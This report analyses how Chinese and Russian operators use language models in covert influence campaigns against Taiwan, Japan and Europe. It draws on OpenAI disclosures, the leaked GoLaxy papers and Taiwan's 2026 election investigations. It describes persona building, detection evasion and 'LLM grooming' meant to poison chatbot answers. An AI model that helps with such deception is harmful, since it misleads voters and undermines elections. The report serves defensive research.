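# Language models in foreign influence operations against Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, the Philippines and Europe

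## What is an influence operation, and where do language models come in?

An influence operation is an attempt to sway opinion or politics in which the actor hides who they are or what they want. Governments ran them long before the internet. In the 1980s the Soviet Union spread the story that the United States had created HIV in a laboratory, and a 2005 study found that 27% of African Americans still believed it. Online operations usually use fake accounts, sham news sites and invented experts. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, counted well over a hundred operations that Meta and Twitter had removed since 2016, from dozens of countries. Operators in China and Russia, some of them contractors, now use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write and manage this material. Their targets include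 Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, the Philippines and much of Europe.

An influence operation can succeed without persuading anyone, for example by rousing people who already agree or by filling the conversation with other topics until an embarrassing story passes.

### What the definition leaves out

Deception sets an influence operation apart from open state media. When a state broadcaster publishes a one-sided article under its own name, readers know the source and can discount it. If fake accounts posing as local residents then share the same article, that sharing is an influence operation. Some definitions differ. The Atlantic Council (2021), a Washington think tank, included anything a state coordinates or supports to influence an audience in its own interest, which would cover state television too. The European Union's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS, 2026),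 instead defines "foreign information manipulation and interference" as behavior, mostly not illegal, that is manipulative, intentional and coordinated and that may harm a society's values or political processes.

The content of an influence operation doesn't have to be false. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts that ChatGPT users in Russia were promoting. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sampled 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, including genuine scholarship under the wrong author's name. The copied work made the site look respectable, and the site also carried an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia.

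Domestic politicians also run influence operations. In 2020 Facebook suspended fake personas linked to Brazilian lawmakers and to President Jair Bolsonaro, and Goldstein and colleagues count such cases as influence operations. This report covers only operations that cross a border. These are still awkward to classify when foreigners covertly join a sincere debate among citizens. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably in China, whose users posed as Americans and complained that data centers were raising electricity bills. Many Americans believe this, so only the operators' false identity distinguishes their posts from sincere ones.

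Researchers call false content "disinformation" when someone spreads it on purpose and "misinformation" when people may be passing it on in good faith, but they can rarely tell which it is from a post alone. In a collection from the Carnegie Endowment (2022), an American research institute, Harpre Ke of the Taiwanese group Doublethink Lab traced a claim that COVID-19 was a combination of SARS and AIDS. The earliest version Ke found, on a Chinese WeChat page, cited a doctor in Wuhan. A later one, in the traditional characters that Taiwanese readers use, cited doctors at National Taiwan University Hospital instead. Ke took the change as a strong sign of deliberate targeting, but could not judge the motives of most people who shared the claim.

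### How a language model works, and who keeps the record

A language model is a large neural network, a program whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the program predicts the next word at each point in an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the word that actually follows slightly more likely. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, on 570 gigabytes of text. Fine-tuning, a second and much cheaper round of training, adjusts the network on a small set of examples so that it follows instructions, for example, or writes in a particular style. To produce text, the finished model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text so far, and repeats.

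Language models are useful to propagandists because they can word the same message differently each time. This makes campaigns harder to find by searching for copied and pasted text, which is how investigators used to catch many of them. The models also write passable German or Japanese for operators who know neither language. Nothing guarantees that the text is true, since models are trained to produce likely words.

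Who can see all this depends on where the model runs. Requests to a hosted model such as ChatGPT go to the computers of its provider, the company that runs the model for others. The provider can store the exchange, refuse the request, or close the account. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia or China, but operators there get in through VPNs, services that disguise a user's location. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download and run on their own machine, so its maker never receives the requests or answers and has no account to close.

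In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) tested this approach by running four small models on ordinary hardware. He gave them eight invented political characters and had them write 11,520 replies to discussions from 180 Reddit threads. The description of the character affected the replies more than the choice of model did. A local copy of one of the four models scored the replies, and no human judged them, so the experiment shows that such a pipeline runs but not whether its output would fool or influence anyone.

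Olejnik also reasoned that covert operators would avoid hosted models, because a third party could expose them, and wrote that nobody had confirmed a significant state operation that used one. That claim depends on what counts as "significant", since OpenAI had by then been closing the accounts of state-linked operators for more than a year. The Chinese accounts in the data center case used American models to attack American AI, although OpenAI had earlier described a Chinese strategy that stresses local open-weight models. OpenAI could not explain the choice.

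### The stages of an operation

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates influence campaigns with up to 100,000 artificial participants, and models a campaign as a cycle that runs from reconnaissance through amplification to evaluation. Real operations follow roughly that course. Operators research their audience, plan, write and translate, build personas, post, and report to superiors. OpenAI's case files include some use of a language model at every stage.

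Operators research what the target public is arguing about and whom it trusts, often in a language they read badly. A language model can translate and summarize for them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user with ties to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, who asked ChatGPT how elections work in Burundi and Cameroon. The user then moved on to planning, and asked the model to edit what looked like a proposal for an election-interference team in Africa, with local agents and mass events. The most ambitious of the proposed projects had a budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the proposal.

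These users mostly wrote and translated text. The Rybar user prompted in Russian and got back batches of short English comments, which then appeared on X and Telegram under apparently unrelated names. The people promoting the Burke Institute told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian. Their website, which they did not write with ChatGPT, contains such a clue. An article on Germany's "traffic-light" government calls it "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light.

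A persona is a fake online identity with an invented name, history and interests. A model can supply the name, biography and profile picture, then keep the tone of the persona's posts consistent. The data center operators posed as immigrants, students, mothers and clerks living in the United States. A more elaborate persona was Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a PhD from the University of Bergen. A ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, wrote articles that ran under his byline on African news sites. OpenAI found the byline on 53 articles. It found no trace of Godsin in the university's library, and it found his photograph on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

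Language models contribute least to posting. They can write code, and the data center operators asked for scripts to automate logins across several platforms, but operations still need to get accounts and followers elsewhere. One Facebook Page in the African operation, "Kenya Watchtower", was originally called "Farmtown5", so the operators had probably bought it.

Operators also use language models for administrative work, such as reporting to their managers. A user in Pakistan, working for a campaign to defend a Russian "cult leader" under arrest in Argentina, pasted his instructions into ChatGPT. They called for 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress updates. Chinese operators have asked the model to polish their work reports, including one on how to keep Facebook from noticing that their accounts were linked. This use has helped investigators because the reports cover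 parts of the operation that didn't involve the model.

### Tool and target

In all of these stages the model is the operator's tool, but it can also be the target. People ask chatbots political questions, and an operator who can change the answers can reach those people without fake followers. An operator can try to do this by publishing propaganda in bulk, hoping that language models will absorb it in training or that chatbots will cite it when they search the live web. Researchers call this LLM (large language model) grooming. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, wrote in the foreword to the EEAS report that operators are already doing it. The Pravda network of pro-Russian websites is the best-known suspect. Operators can attempt this without using a language model, and the attempt can fail, so evidence about how they use language models does not show whether they are trying to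 change chatbots' answers or succeeding.

### Three grades of evidence

Evidence that an operation used a language model varies widely in strength. Observed use is what a provider saw in its own records, as when OpenAI found accounts in Russia generating posts for the Burke Institute. Claimed use appears only in the operators' own documents or sales material. For example, a monthly report by a user linked to Chinese police named the local models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI could not confirm their use. Inferred use is what outsiders deduce from published content, such as a model's refusal message that an operator carelessly posted.

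Observed use is the most reliable of these, but it covers only one company's customers, so it misses operators who run open-weight models on private servers. Claimed use can fill that gap, though staff writing to their superiors have good reason to exaggerate. Inferred use seldom identifies the model, and even more rarely the person using it. EEAS's estimate that one in four of the 540 incidents it detected in 2025 involved AI tools is mostly inferred. The estimate also includes synthetic audio and video, and EEAS cautions that its sample does not represent all such activity.

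### The Breakout Scale

Most investigators separately grade how far an operation spread, using a scale that Ben Nimmo, a veteran of the field, set out in 2020 in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*. The grade depends first on how many platforms carry the material and how many communities see it. A community here is a set of like-minded people with a common source of news, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. From Category Four upward, the grade depends on who repeats the material outside social media and what happens as a result. Most of the examples below come from Nimmo's later essay in the Carnegie Endowment collection.

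| Category | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, one community | Twitter bots that repost only one another |
| 2 | Several platforms but one community, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation, put forgeries on more than 300 platforms and forums, where real users mostly ignored them |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Spamouflage, a Chinese operation, spread among influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela in late 2020 |
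| 4 | Mainstream media repeat the material uncritically | The *Los Angeles Times* embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts in a 2017 story about Starbucks |
| 5 | A celebrity or politician amplifies it | Jeremy Corbyn, then Britain's opposition leader, unveiled documents that Secondary Infektion had planted before the 2019 election |
| 6 | A policy response, some other concrete action, or a call for violence | Pakistan summoned the Swiss ambassador over an event staged by the Indian Chronicles operation |

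A grade fits one moment in a campaign better than the whole campaign. One Spamouflage video from November 2020 was posted on three platforms but reached no audience beyond the operation's own accounts, which put it in Category Two. Another reached Category Five when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted it to 1.7 million followers. Publicity can also raise the grade, so Nimmo advised telling the platforms about a Category Three operation before telling the public.

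The scale measures an operation's potential to change minds, so a Category Five operation may not have changed any. It also suits operations designed to go viral. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that it misses those that work by building relationships, such as a network of fake personas for hire that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reported in April 2025. The paper also proposes counting one-to-one conversations with an AI and the information a model retains from training, since the scale does not treat either as a platform or a community. A successful case of LLM grooming could therefore score very low on the current scale.

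### The forecasts of 2023 and the first report of 2024

Goldstein and colleagues made the main early forecast, which grew out of an October 2021 workshop where OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and a Georgetown University research center gathered 30 specialists. The researchers expected cheaper text to draw in more propagandists, favor firms that run campaigns for hire and make campaigns easier to enlarge. They thought new tactics might emerge, such as chatbots that try to persuade one person at a time. They expected messages to improve most where propagandists knew little of the target's language and culture, and campaigns to become harder to discover once they no longer relied on copied text. They were highly confident that the models would be useful to propagandists but much less sure how. They also left open when easy tools for generating text would reach the public. ChatGPT was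 already available when their study appeared in January 2023.

Sixteen months later, OpenAI published its first report on the subject, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024). It covered five operations over three months. Two were Russian. Bad Grammar posted short political comments on Telegram, and Doppelganger produced comments in English, French, German, Italian and Polish. The others were the Chinese operation Spamouflage, an Iranian group that published long articles on its own website, and STOIC, a commercial company in Israel. All five mixed AI text with older kinds of material, such as posts written by people and recycled memes.

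The forecasters had correctly predicted higher volume, fewer language errors and, in the case of STOIC, the use of firms for hire. Their other predictions had not yet come true. Several operators used the models to write replies to their own posts because no one else was replying. None of the five operations scored above Category Two. Nimmo, by then OpenAI's principal investigator, told reporters that the operators still faced "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it", according to a story carried by the American public radio station WFDD.

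That was in May 2024. By February 2026, OpenAI had placed two operations at the low end of Category Four because news sites in Argentina and Africa had run the operations' articles. This report covers the later evidence country by country, beginning with Taiwan.

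## What has been found in Taiwan?

China claims Taiwan as its territory, and Taiwan's elected government rejects the claim. Beijing calls the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) separatist and refuses to deal with it, but stays in contact with the main opposition party, the Kuomintang (KMT). Suspected Chinese propaganda in Taiwan mostly attacks the DPP.

### The GoLaxy documents

The fullest description of how a Chinese organization meant to use AI against Taiwan comes from the internal papers of GoLaxy, a Beijing company that monitors public opinion for Chinese businesses and government bodies. In April 2025 a colleague sent a link to 399 pages of them to Brett Goldstein, a former US government technologist at Vanderbilt University. (He is not the Goldstein who led the 2023 forecast.) According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, he used a language model that night to work out what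 the Chinese text said, then brought in Brett Benson, a political scientist who speaks Mandarin and has lived in Taiwan, and who was skeptical at first. Goldstein and Benson have since made the archive public in *The GoLaxy Documents*. Doublethink Lab, the Taiwanese group that traced the COVID-19 rumor, analyzed the material on Taiwan.

An employee unhappy about pay and working conditions seems to have leaked the papers, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). Most of them are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so part of the archive is older than the kind of AI GoLaxy now advertises.

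GoLaxy describes itself as a private enterprise, but a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it in 2010 (Defense One, 2025), and its investors include Sugon, a state-controlled supercomputer company. It is part of an industry that the German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) traces to the Communist Party's belief that its own offices could not control online debate without outside technology. Companies in this market have to impress officials to get work, and some of the GoLaxy papers are sales pitches.

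### How GoPro is supposed to work

GoLaxy's main product is the Intelligent Propaganda System, or GoPro. In a pitch apparently prepared for senior leaders of the Academy, GoLaxy's staff described four steps in which the system monitors public discussion, identifies key people, writes material for them, and posts it through accounts that the company controls. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan*, an article on Doublethink Lab's analysis, explains each step.

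GoPro starts by collecting posts and articles in bulk. The New York Times found figures of 1.8 million WeChat articles a day, plus four million posts from X and 10,000 from Facebook. Software then tracks which stories are gaining attention and the political line of the main media outlets and accounts.

Next, the system picks out individuals from a large group of users. In an example from Hong Kong around the time of the 2020 national security law, GoLaxy claimed to have narrowed 180,000 Twitter users to about 3,000 key actors and more than 100 opinion leaders.

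GoLaxy built a database on Taiwan that includes 170 detailed files on politicians, among them President Lai Ching-te and his predecessor, Tsai Ing-wen. The files list each politician's party, career, birthplace, residence, education and religion. The database also covers 75 political parties, more than 13,000 religious organizations and nearly 24,000 civic associations. Doublethink Lab also counted about 23 million household registration records, roughly one per resident, and concluded that they came from closed databases. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with GoLaxy's statement to The New York Times that its products rely mainly on open-source data.

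The database links people and organizations in a "knowledge graph", which records who is connected to whom and how. An operator could search it for politicians allied with the DPP who lead anti-China campaigns in a given town. Each party's entry has a field for its attitude toward China. In a separate project, GoLaxy's staff planned to collect at least 50,000 news articles about Taiwan and sort the people in them into hardliners, friendly figures, swing figures and objective ones, with at least 1,000 in each group. According to Taipei Times (2026), the stated purpose was to tailor campaigns to divide Taiwanese society.

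Writing is the only step that clearly needs a language model, because older software can handle the collecting, sorting and posting. GoLaxy's staff described tools that draft text, reword a draft in several styles, and combine sources into long articles for a chosen audience. They also planned at least 100 virtual personas that would imitate the tastes and speech of their targets. The personas would converse in Mandarin, English and Hoklo, which many Taiwanese speak at home, across ten scripted situations. Benson told The Record that the personas' adaptability struck him most. The archive contains only a plan for these personas, so it doesn't show that GoLaxy ever had 100 of them talking to anyone.

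GoPro then posts the material through hundreds of automated accounts on Twitter, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, which workers control from one dashboard. GoLaxy's staff conceded that this step was a bottleneck, because it is hard to build many convincing fake accounts before the platforms notice. Their remedy was to give each worker one device and one cluster of accounts, and to use foreign phone numbers and disguised internet addresses.

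### GoLaxy and the 2024 election

Two GoLaxy documents date from the campaign for Taiwan's January 2024 presidential and legislative elections. One is a weekly report on Taiwanese public opinion for November 25 to December 1, 2023. It draws on 634,448 online items, compares the messages of the three main parties, and notes when media coverage of a candidate jumped. The other, from December 2023, recommends specific messages that GoLaxy or others could push to exploit differences in Taiwanese opinion.

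If the papers are genuine, GoLaxy was monitoring the election and advising on election propaganda. The New York Times could not tell from the documents whether the company used GoPro to write or distribute any propaganda automatically, or how effective its campaigns in Taiwan had been.

Some evidence suggests that GoLaxy ran accounts itself as well as advising. According to the papers, it used fake Facebook accounts during China's COVID lockdowns to spread Elon Musk's praise of Beijing's pandemic policy, apparently with little effect. Doublethink Lab also found four social media accounts that it is confident GoLaxy ran. GoLaxy engineers whose names and photographs appear in the papers had followed or befriended two of them. However, the pitch described hundreds of accounts, and the link to GoLaxy doesn't show that a model wrote the posts on these four.

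Other passages are sales talk. GoLaxy's staff wrote that GoPro could already "perform rapid counterattacks" and that it had "already produced certain political effects in relevant state departments", but they named no campaign and gave no measurements. Goldstein and Benson nevertheless wrote in 2025 that AI-driven propaganda was "operational". James Mulvenon, who has studied Chinese information operations for years, called GoLaxy "incredibly important" and well connected to the security services, but doubted whether "the Chinese can actually do the things they say they can". His caution seems right, because the papers claim that GoLaxy used language models against Taiwan but don't demonstrate it.

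The evidence of the company's ties to the state is stronger than the evidence about its technology. The clients named in one of the papers include the Taiwan Affairs Office, which handles Beijing's policy toward the island, and a military unit in Fuzhou that runs psychological operations against Taiwan. Other papers describe work for the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency. Former US officials told The New York Times that American intelligence had confirmed this work.

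GoLaxy denied nearly all of this. It said it was not building a bot network or a psychological profiling system, had done no work on Hong Kong or any election, and had no affiliation with any government body. After reporters asked for comment, it began deleting references to its government work from its website, and Goldstein saw the pages disappear almost in real time.

Investigators did see AI-made propaganda from another source during the 2024 campaign. The long-running Chinese network Spamouflage used AI-generated newsreaders to promote a "secret history" that smeared President Tsai. Jao (2026), in *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI*, notes that the propaganda drew almost no engagement from real users.

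### A prompt left in a post

Better evidence of language model use came in February 2026, when a Chinese content farm, an outlet that produces articles in bulk at low cost, accidentally left a line of its AI prompt in a post. The line asked for an article to be rewritten for a Taiwanese audience, in Traditional Chinese, within 500 words and without losing historical accuracy. Somebody removed it within two minutes, but it stayed in the post's editing history, where a team led by Austin Wang, a political scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, and the RAND Corporation, found it. The OECD's *Chinese AI-Generated Propaganda Targets Taiwanese Social Media* (2026), an AI incident log entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that such prompts appeared on Facebook pages run by Chinese operators.

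Investigators usually have to infer an article's intended audience from its text, but here the operator named Taiwan in the prompt. Jao points out that this is stronger evidence of an effort aimed at Taiwan than Traditional Chinese text alone would be. People in Hong Kong, Macau and many Chinese communities abroad also read traditional characters. The word "rewrite" in the prompt shows that the operator already had an article and used the model to adapt it for Taiwan. This was probably done with little human attention, since the prompt was published with the text.

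This is about the strongest kind of inferred use, but the leaked line doesn't show a political motive. A content farm might target Taiwanese readers only for advertising money. The claim that this was state propaganda depends on who ran the pages and what else they published. One leaked line also isn't enough to estimate how many of the farm's other articles a model wrote.

Operators more often make the opposite mistake of forgetting to adapt their text, which is less informative. ChinaTalk's *AI Slopaganda in the KMT Election* describes YouTube channels that took sides in the contest for the leadership of the KMT. One posted heartwarming stories about Taiwanese kindness to foreigners for three months, then switched to an AI-generated woman who praised Cheng Li-wun, now the party's leader, and disparaged DPP politicians. Other channels had started with wildlife or erotic stories. Many had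 subtitles in the simplified characters used in mainland China, a good clue that the makers came from there. The subtitles don't prove that a government ordered the videos, or show whether a language model wrote the scripts.

In November 2026 Taiwanese security officials described another group of content farms, with names such as "WeTalk", and said that Beijing had set them up. According to *北京介選又出招！設內容農場、臉書粉專 冒用台灣學者名義發文* (2026), a report from the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN, the sites automatically republished pro-Beijing news and ran columns under the names of dozens of real Taiwanese scholars who had not written them. The accounts were active during office hours. The officials said the operators combined AI with fake accounts to gain attention. Without a slip like the one in February, the claim about AI remains a weak inference, though the stolen names are good evidence of deception.

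### Operations that seem to manage without a model

Some Chinese operations against Taiwan show no sign of using a language model. In March 2026, Meta reported that it had removed a China-based network posing as Taiwanese. Its operators used internet addresses in Taiwan and ran several Facebook pages that promoted Beijing's views and criticized the DPP. They also spent about $15,000 on advertisements, paid for in Hong Kong dollars, Chinese yuan and New Taiwan dollars. Jao judges that they coordinated the network by hand. Operators who already write Chinese need translation less than Russians posting in German.

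An even simpler method for Chinese state media is to quote Taiwanese critics of the government. Malay Mail's *Chinese state media amplify Taiwan opposition voices to undermine DPP government* (2026), a Reuters investigation with the Taipei research group IORG, gives the example of a 51-second clip on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, in which Cheng accuses President Lai of dragging Taiwan down "a road to death" by pursuing independence. The clip soon appeared on Facebook and YouTube. Cheng did say this, and a party outlet posted the clip openly, so the original post was not an influence operation.

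### The count before the 2026 local elections

Taiwan voted for mayors and county chiefs on November 28, 2026, in a test of support for the DPP before the presidential election in early 2028. In October, the National Security Bureau, the island's top intelligence agency, told lawmakers that China had spread more than 2.5 million "disputed or false" items aimed at Taiwan in the first nine months of the year. That was up about 48% from 1.69 million a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026), a Reuters story. SETN's *中共操認知戰介選！國安局示警：「臉書飆近7成、Threads翻倍」成主戰場* (2026) reported that nearly 70% of the items were on Facebook and that Threads' share had doubled.

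This number counts items that the bureau collected and classed as disputed, whether a person, a script or a model produced them, so it does not measure AI use. It could also rise because the bureau looked harder, or because "disputed" covers opinions as well as falsehoods. The comparison year, 2025, was not quiet either. Taiwan held recall votes that summer against lawmakers friendly to China. NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote in 2026 that Doublethink Lab had found 51 China-linked accounts that posed as Taiwanese women to influence the votes.

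The bureau separately told lawmakers that China used AI to gather information on Taiwanese current affairs, candidates' policies and polls, and to shape its operations accordingly. It also listed AI-generated videos among China's tactics, along with content farms, fake accounts and floods of coordinated comments. The bureau may have sources it can't reveal, but it gave no public examples of a model doing the research, so outsiders can treat that claim only as an inference. The bureau also answers to a government whose party is the main target of China's operations.

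Beijing has long denied interfering in Taiwanese elections or spreading disinformation. The Taiwan Affairs Office did not respond when Reuters asked about the bureau's report, or when Reuters asked a month later about suspicious accounts on Threads.

### The flagged accounts and Meta's reply

In the weeks before the vote, officials gave Meta a list of nearly 2,700 accounts that they suspected of belonging to a Chinese campaign on Threads, a text-based platform popular in Taiwan. Reuters saw the internal reports, and AsiaOne published its story as *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026). Almost all the accounts were less than four months old. Of the 2,400 that the officials analyzed, 74% listed China as their location, about 25% listed none and 1% listed Russia. These accounts fell into 27 clusters with similar Chinese names and different numbers,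 which suggested that somebody had created them in batches. The officials concluded that operators in China or Russia had created them, "likely" to influence the elections.

Meta agreed that the accounts were fake and removed them. But a spokesperson said that Meta's own systems had already disabled many, that none of these "low-quality fake accounts" had posted about election topics, and that most had no followers.

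That contradicts what Taiwanese officials had been saying. One told Reuters that the accounts often began as ordinary Taiwanese users interested in something like fortune-telling, then suddenly criticized the government, attacked candidates and announced that they were too disappointed to vote. A few days earlier, SETN's *抓到！中國出手介選／中、俄逾兩千帳號滲透 國安揪網軍操縱輿論痕跡* (2026) had quoted security officials on more than 2,000 Chinese and Russian Threads accounts. These had switched from lifestyle, group-buying or sports posts to long political essays, apparently on a schedule. Some posed as DPP supporters, and others made tarot predictions about the result.

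Meta is in a better position to know what an account posted, but it has reasons to play down a problem on its platform. The officials may have been describing a few active accounts while Meta described the typical one, or they may have seen more accounts than were on the list they passed on. The location labels fit Meta's version better, because operators who want to pass for Taiwanese don't usually list China as their home. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because the accounts are gone and the list is in internal reports. Nobody has produced evidence that a language model wrote the posts. A simple script can register accounts in batches, and either a model or a person with a posting tool could publish long essays on a schedule.

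At about the same time, officials gave Meta a second list of about 260 accounts that had spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos. *中國疑大舉介入台灣選舉！《路透》揭2700可疑帳號、AI影片鎖定沈伯* (曾, 2026) treats the two lists separately. The videos drew 2.35 million comments, shares and other interactions, or about 1,100 per video, and most attacked DPP politicians and policies. Meta's description of accounts with no followers and no election posts can't apply to these accounts. Some of the videos accused Puma Shen, the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei, of bullying as a student, which Shen denies.

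A joint investigation by the BBC and The Reporter, a Taiwanese news outlet, traced a second set of AI-faked videos, more than 500 of them, to a Chinese network. The videos attacked the DPP, chiefly President Lai and Shen. According to SETN's *數千萬觀看！AI深偽片狂攻賴清德、沈伯洋 BBC找到背後「真正兇手」* (2026), the clues were simplified characters and a posting pattern that followed the working day, and the videos drew tens of millions of views. Both sets of videos are good evidence that image and voice generators were used. A language model may have written the scripts, but nobody has shown that it did.

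### Vanderbilt's personas and Doublethink Lab's study

Vanderbilt's researchers returned to Taiwan in the autumn of 2026 to look for the kind of operation GoLaxy had advertised. Working with Doublethink Lab, they used their own tool, which compares language patterns, tone and word choice to separate human users from automated accounts. *Personas falsas impulsionadas por IA estão em ação nas eleições de Taiwan* (Barnes, 2026), a New York Times story that a Brazilian site published in Portuguese, reported their findings four days before the vote. In October and November they found accounts that posted about food, animals and celebrities and then gradually introduced support for China and unification. *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (webindia123, 2026), a summary of the same story, adds that some accounts accused the DPP of corruption, while others pretended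 to support the DPP but interacted with pro-China accounts in ways that spread Beijing's messages.

Several accounts had spent months posting provocative AI-generated images on Instagram, then turned to politics on Threads as the elections approached. The researchers also found what they called "cyberborgs", accounts that combine AI-made images with text written by human operators. Some accounts posted on a business-hours schedule, so people were still doing much of the work. Benson said that the campaign was run with considerable patience, and that AI made it easier to invent identities that could become established in an online community.

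The researchers looked for the messages tailored to particular kinds of people that GoLaxy had been exploring, but found no evidence of them. This is some evidence that such messages weren't used, though well-tailored ones would be hard to detect from outside. The researchers did infer that AI was used, and this inference is stronger for the images than for the text, because software that judges authorship from style makes mistakes, especially on short social media posts.

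Doublethink Lab published its own study of the elections on December 4. It covered suspected China-linked accounts on Threads that had published thousands of posts, most of them critical of the DPP. Posts from 100 of these accounts drew more than 25 million views, an average of more than 250,000 per account, according to CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026). A few very popular posts may account for much of that total, and one person can account for many views. The figures are not evidence that the posts changed any votes or that a language model wrote them. Doublethink Lab is less detached than Vanderbilt, since Puma Shen used to chair it.

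### Which findings concern the same accounts?

Some of these findings probably overlap, so adding the numbers together would overstate the campaign. No one has published a comparison of the lists, so the matches below are based on platform, dates and behavior. None of the evidence comes from a provider's own records, so none of it counts as observed use.

| Accounts | Likely overlap | AI use |
|---|---|---|
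| Nearly 2,700 on Threads, flagged to Meta | Almost certainly include the "more than 2,000" that SETN reported in mid-November | No public evidence |
| About 260 with AI-made videos | Possibly some of the BBC's 500 videos | Inferred, for video |
| Vanderbilt's personas | Possibly some of Doublethink Lab's accounts | Inferred, for images and some text |
| Doublethink Lab's 100 most-viewed | Possibly some of Vanderbilt's, few if any of the flagged 2,700 | Not shown by the reach figures |
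| Accounts that President Lai described on November 4 | Not the 2,400 that officials analyzed | No public evidence |

The Vanderbilt personas are probably not on the government's list of 2,700. Some had long histories on Instagram, where officials told Reuters they had found no accounts resembling the flagged ones. The flagged accounts were also nearly all under four months old. If Meta is right that most accounts on the list had no followers, Doublethink Lab's 100 accounts don't fit it either, though Threads shows people posts from accounts they don't follow. The Vanderbilt and Doublethink Lab accounts are the most likely to overlap, because the two groups worked together on the same platform in the same weeks.

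高 (2026) reported in *示警社群出現大量可疑帳號！賴清德：民主選舉不能受到不當干預* that President Lai, who also chairs the DPP, told a party meeting on November 4 about suspicious accounts with foreign phone numbers that listed Taiwan as their location. The accounts that officials analyzed listed China, Russia or no location. GoLaxy's instructions for avoiding detection also mention foreign phone numbers, but so many operators use them that this is weak evidence of a link. No public evidence connects GoLaxy to any of the 2026 accounts.

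After the vote, Taiwan AI Labs, a research organization, and the German Institute Taipei, Germany's de facto embassy, reported on another group, 641 coordinated accounts that seldom posted but commented heavily. The accounts spread attacks on Shen from an anonymous website, which released up to 90% of its allegations in the last 72 hours before polling. They also urged people to put questions to Meta's chatbot, apparently to get around content moderation. According to SETN's *抹黑沈伯洋「藍色天空」手法全曝光！杜奕瑾揭641網軍跨戰場洗版* (2026), the investigators called the operation highly localized. That could mean it was run by Taiwanese or by foreigners who know Taiwan well.

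## What has been found in Japan, South Korea and the Philippines?

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT for help planning a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. This evidence comes from the provider's own records, whereas in the Taiwan cases investigators could only judge from outside whether a model had written anything.

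### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, a user asked ChatGPT to help turn six lines of attack into a plan for discrediting Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's first female prime minister. Takaichi had publicly criticized the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped replying.

At the end of the month, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The operators had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The report covered five of the six original topics, and OpenAI found material online that matched some of them.

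| Line of attack in the plan | In the status report? | Matching material that OpenAI described |
|---|---|---|
| Post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi | Yes | Tweets calling her one of the world's most dangerous women |
| Attack her stance on immigration, with emails to politicians from fake foreign residents | Yes | None |
| Stir up anger over the cost of living, using fake accounts and local internet users | Yes | None |
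| Accuse her of far-right leanings | Yes | A hashtag and several memes |
| Stir up anger over American tariffs, to distract from relations with China | Yes | Memes about beef imports and Japanese farming |
| Praise living conditions in Inner Mongolia | No | None |

The operators seem to have dropped the subject that provoked the campaign. The user also wrote that they had asked Japanese influencers for support, but did not name any.

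The status report listed the campaign's hashtags, including one that translates as "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for that hashtag and found a small number of posts using it on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, from late October onward. One meme pasted Takaichi into a photograph of the head of Issuikai, a Japanese nationalist group, and claimed that the two had met in secret. Another complained that American beef had taken half of Japan's market. Its headline was in Chinese, even though it was meant for Japanese readers.

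In November, accounts began posting the same memes under a slightly different hashtag that said the same thing in more natural Japanese. A YouTube channel created on October 27 had used both versions with the same video, so OpenAI concluded that the operators had probably corrected their own slogan. Apparently they hadn't checked it with a fluent Japanese speaker or a good language model before the launch. By November the accounts were also attacking Takaichi in English, because she had suggested that Japan could offer military help if China attacked Taiwan.

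One X account connects this campaign to older ones. On November 19 it posted five tweets with the original hashtag. Its only earlier activity was a burst of replies in January 2025 that insulted "Teacher Li", a well-known Chinese dissident, and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. Investigators had already linked Chinese public security forces to campaigns against both.

A hashtag this rare is unlikely to match by coincidence, so the status report almost certainly described a real operation, though hardly anyone saw its posts. The evidence about who ran it is less complete, because OpenAI published little on how it linked the user to law enforcement, and the user may have claimed credit for other people's work in reporting to superiors.

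### What the refusal achieved

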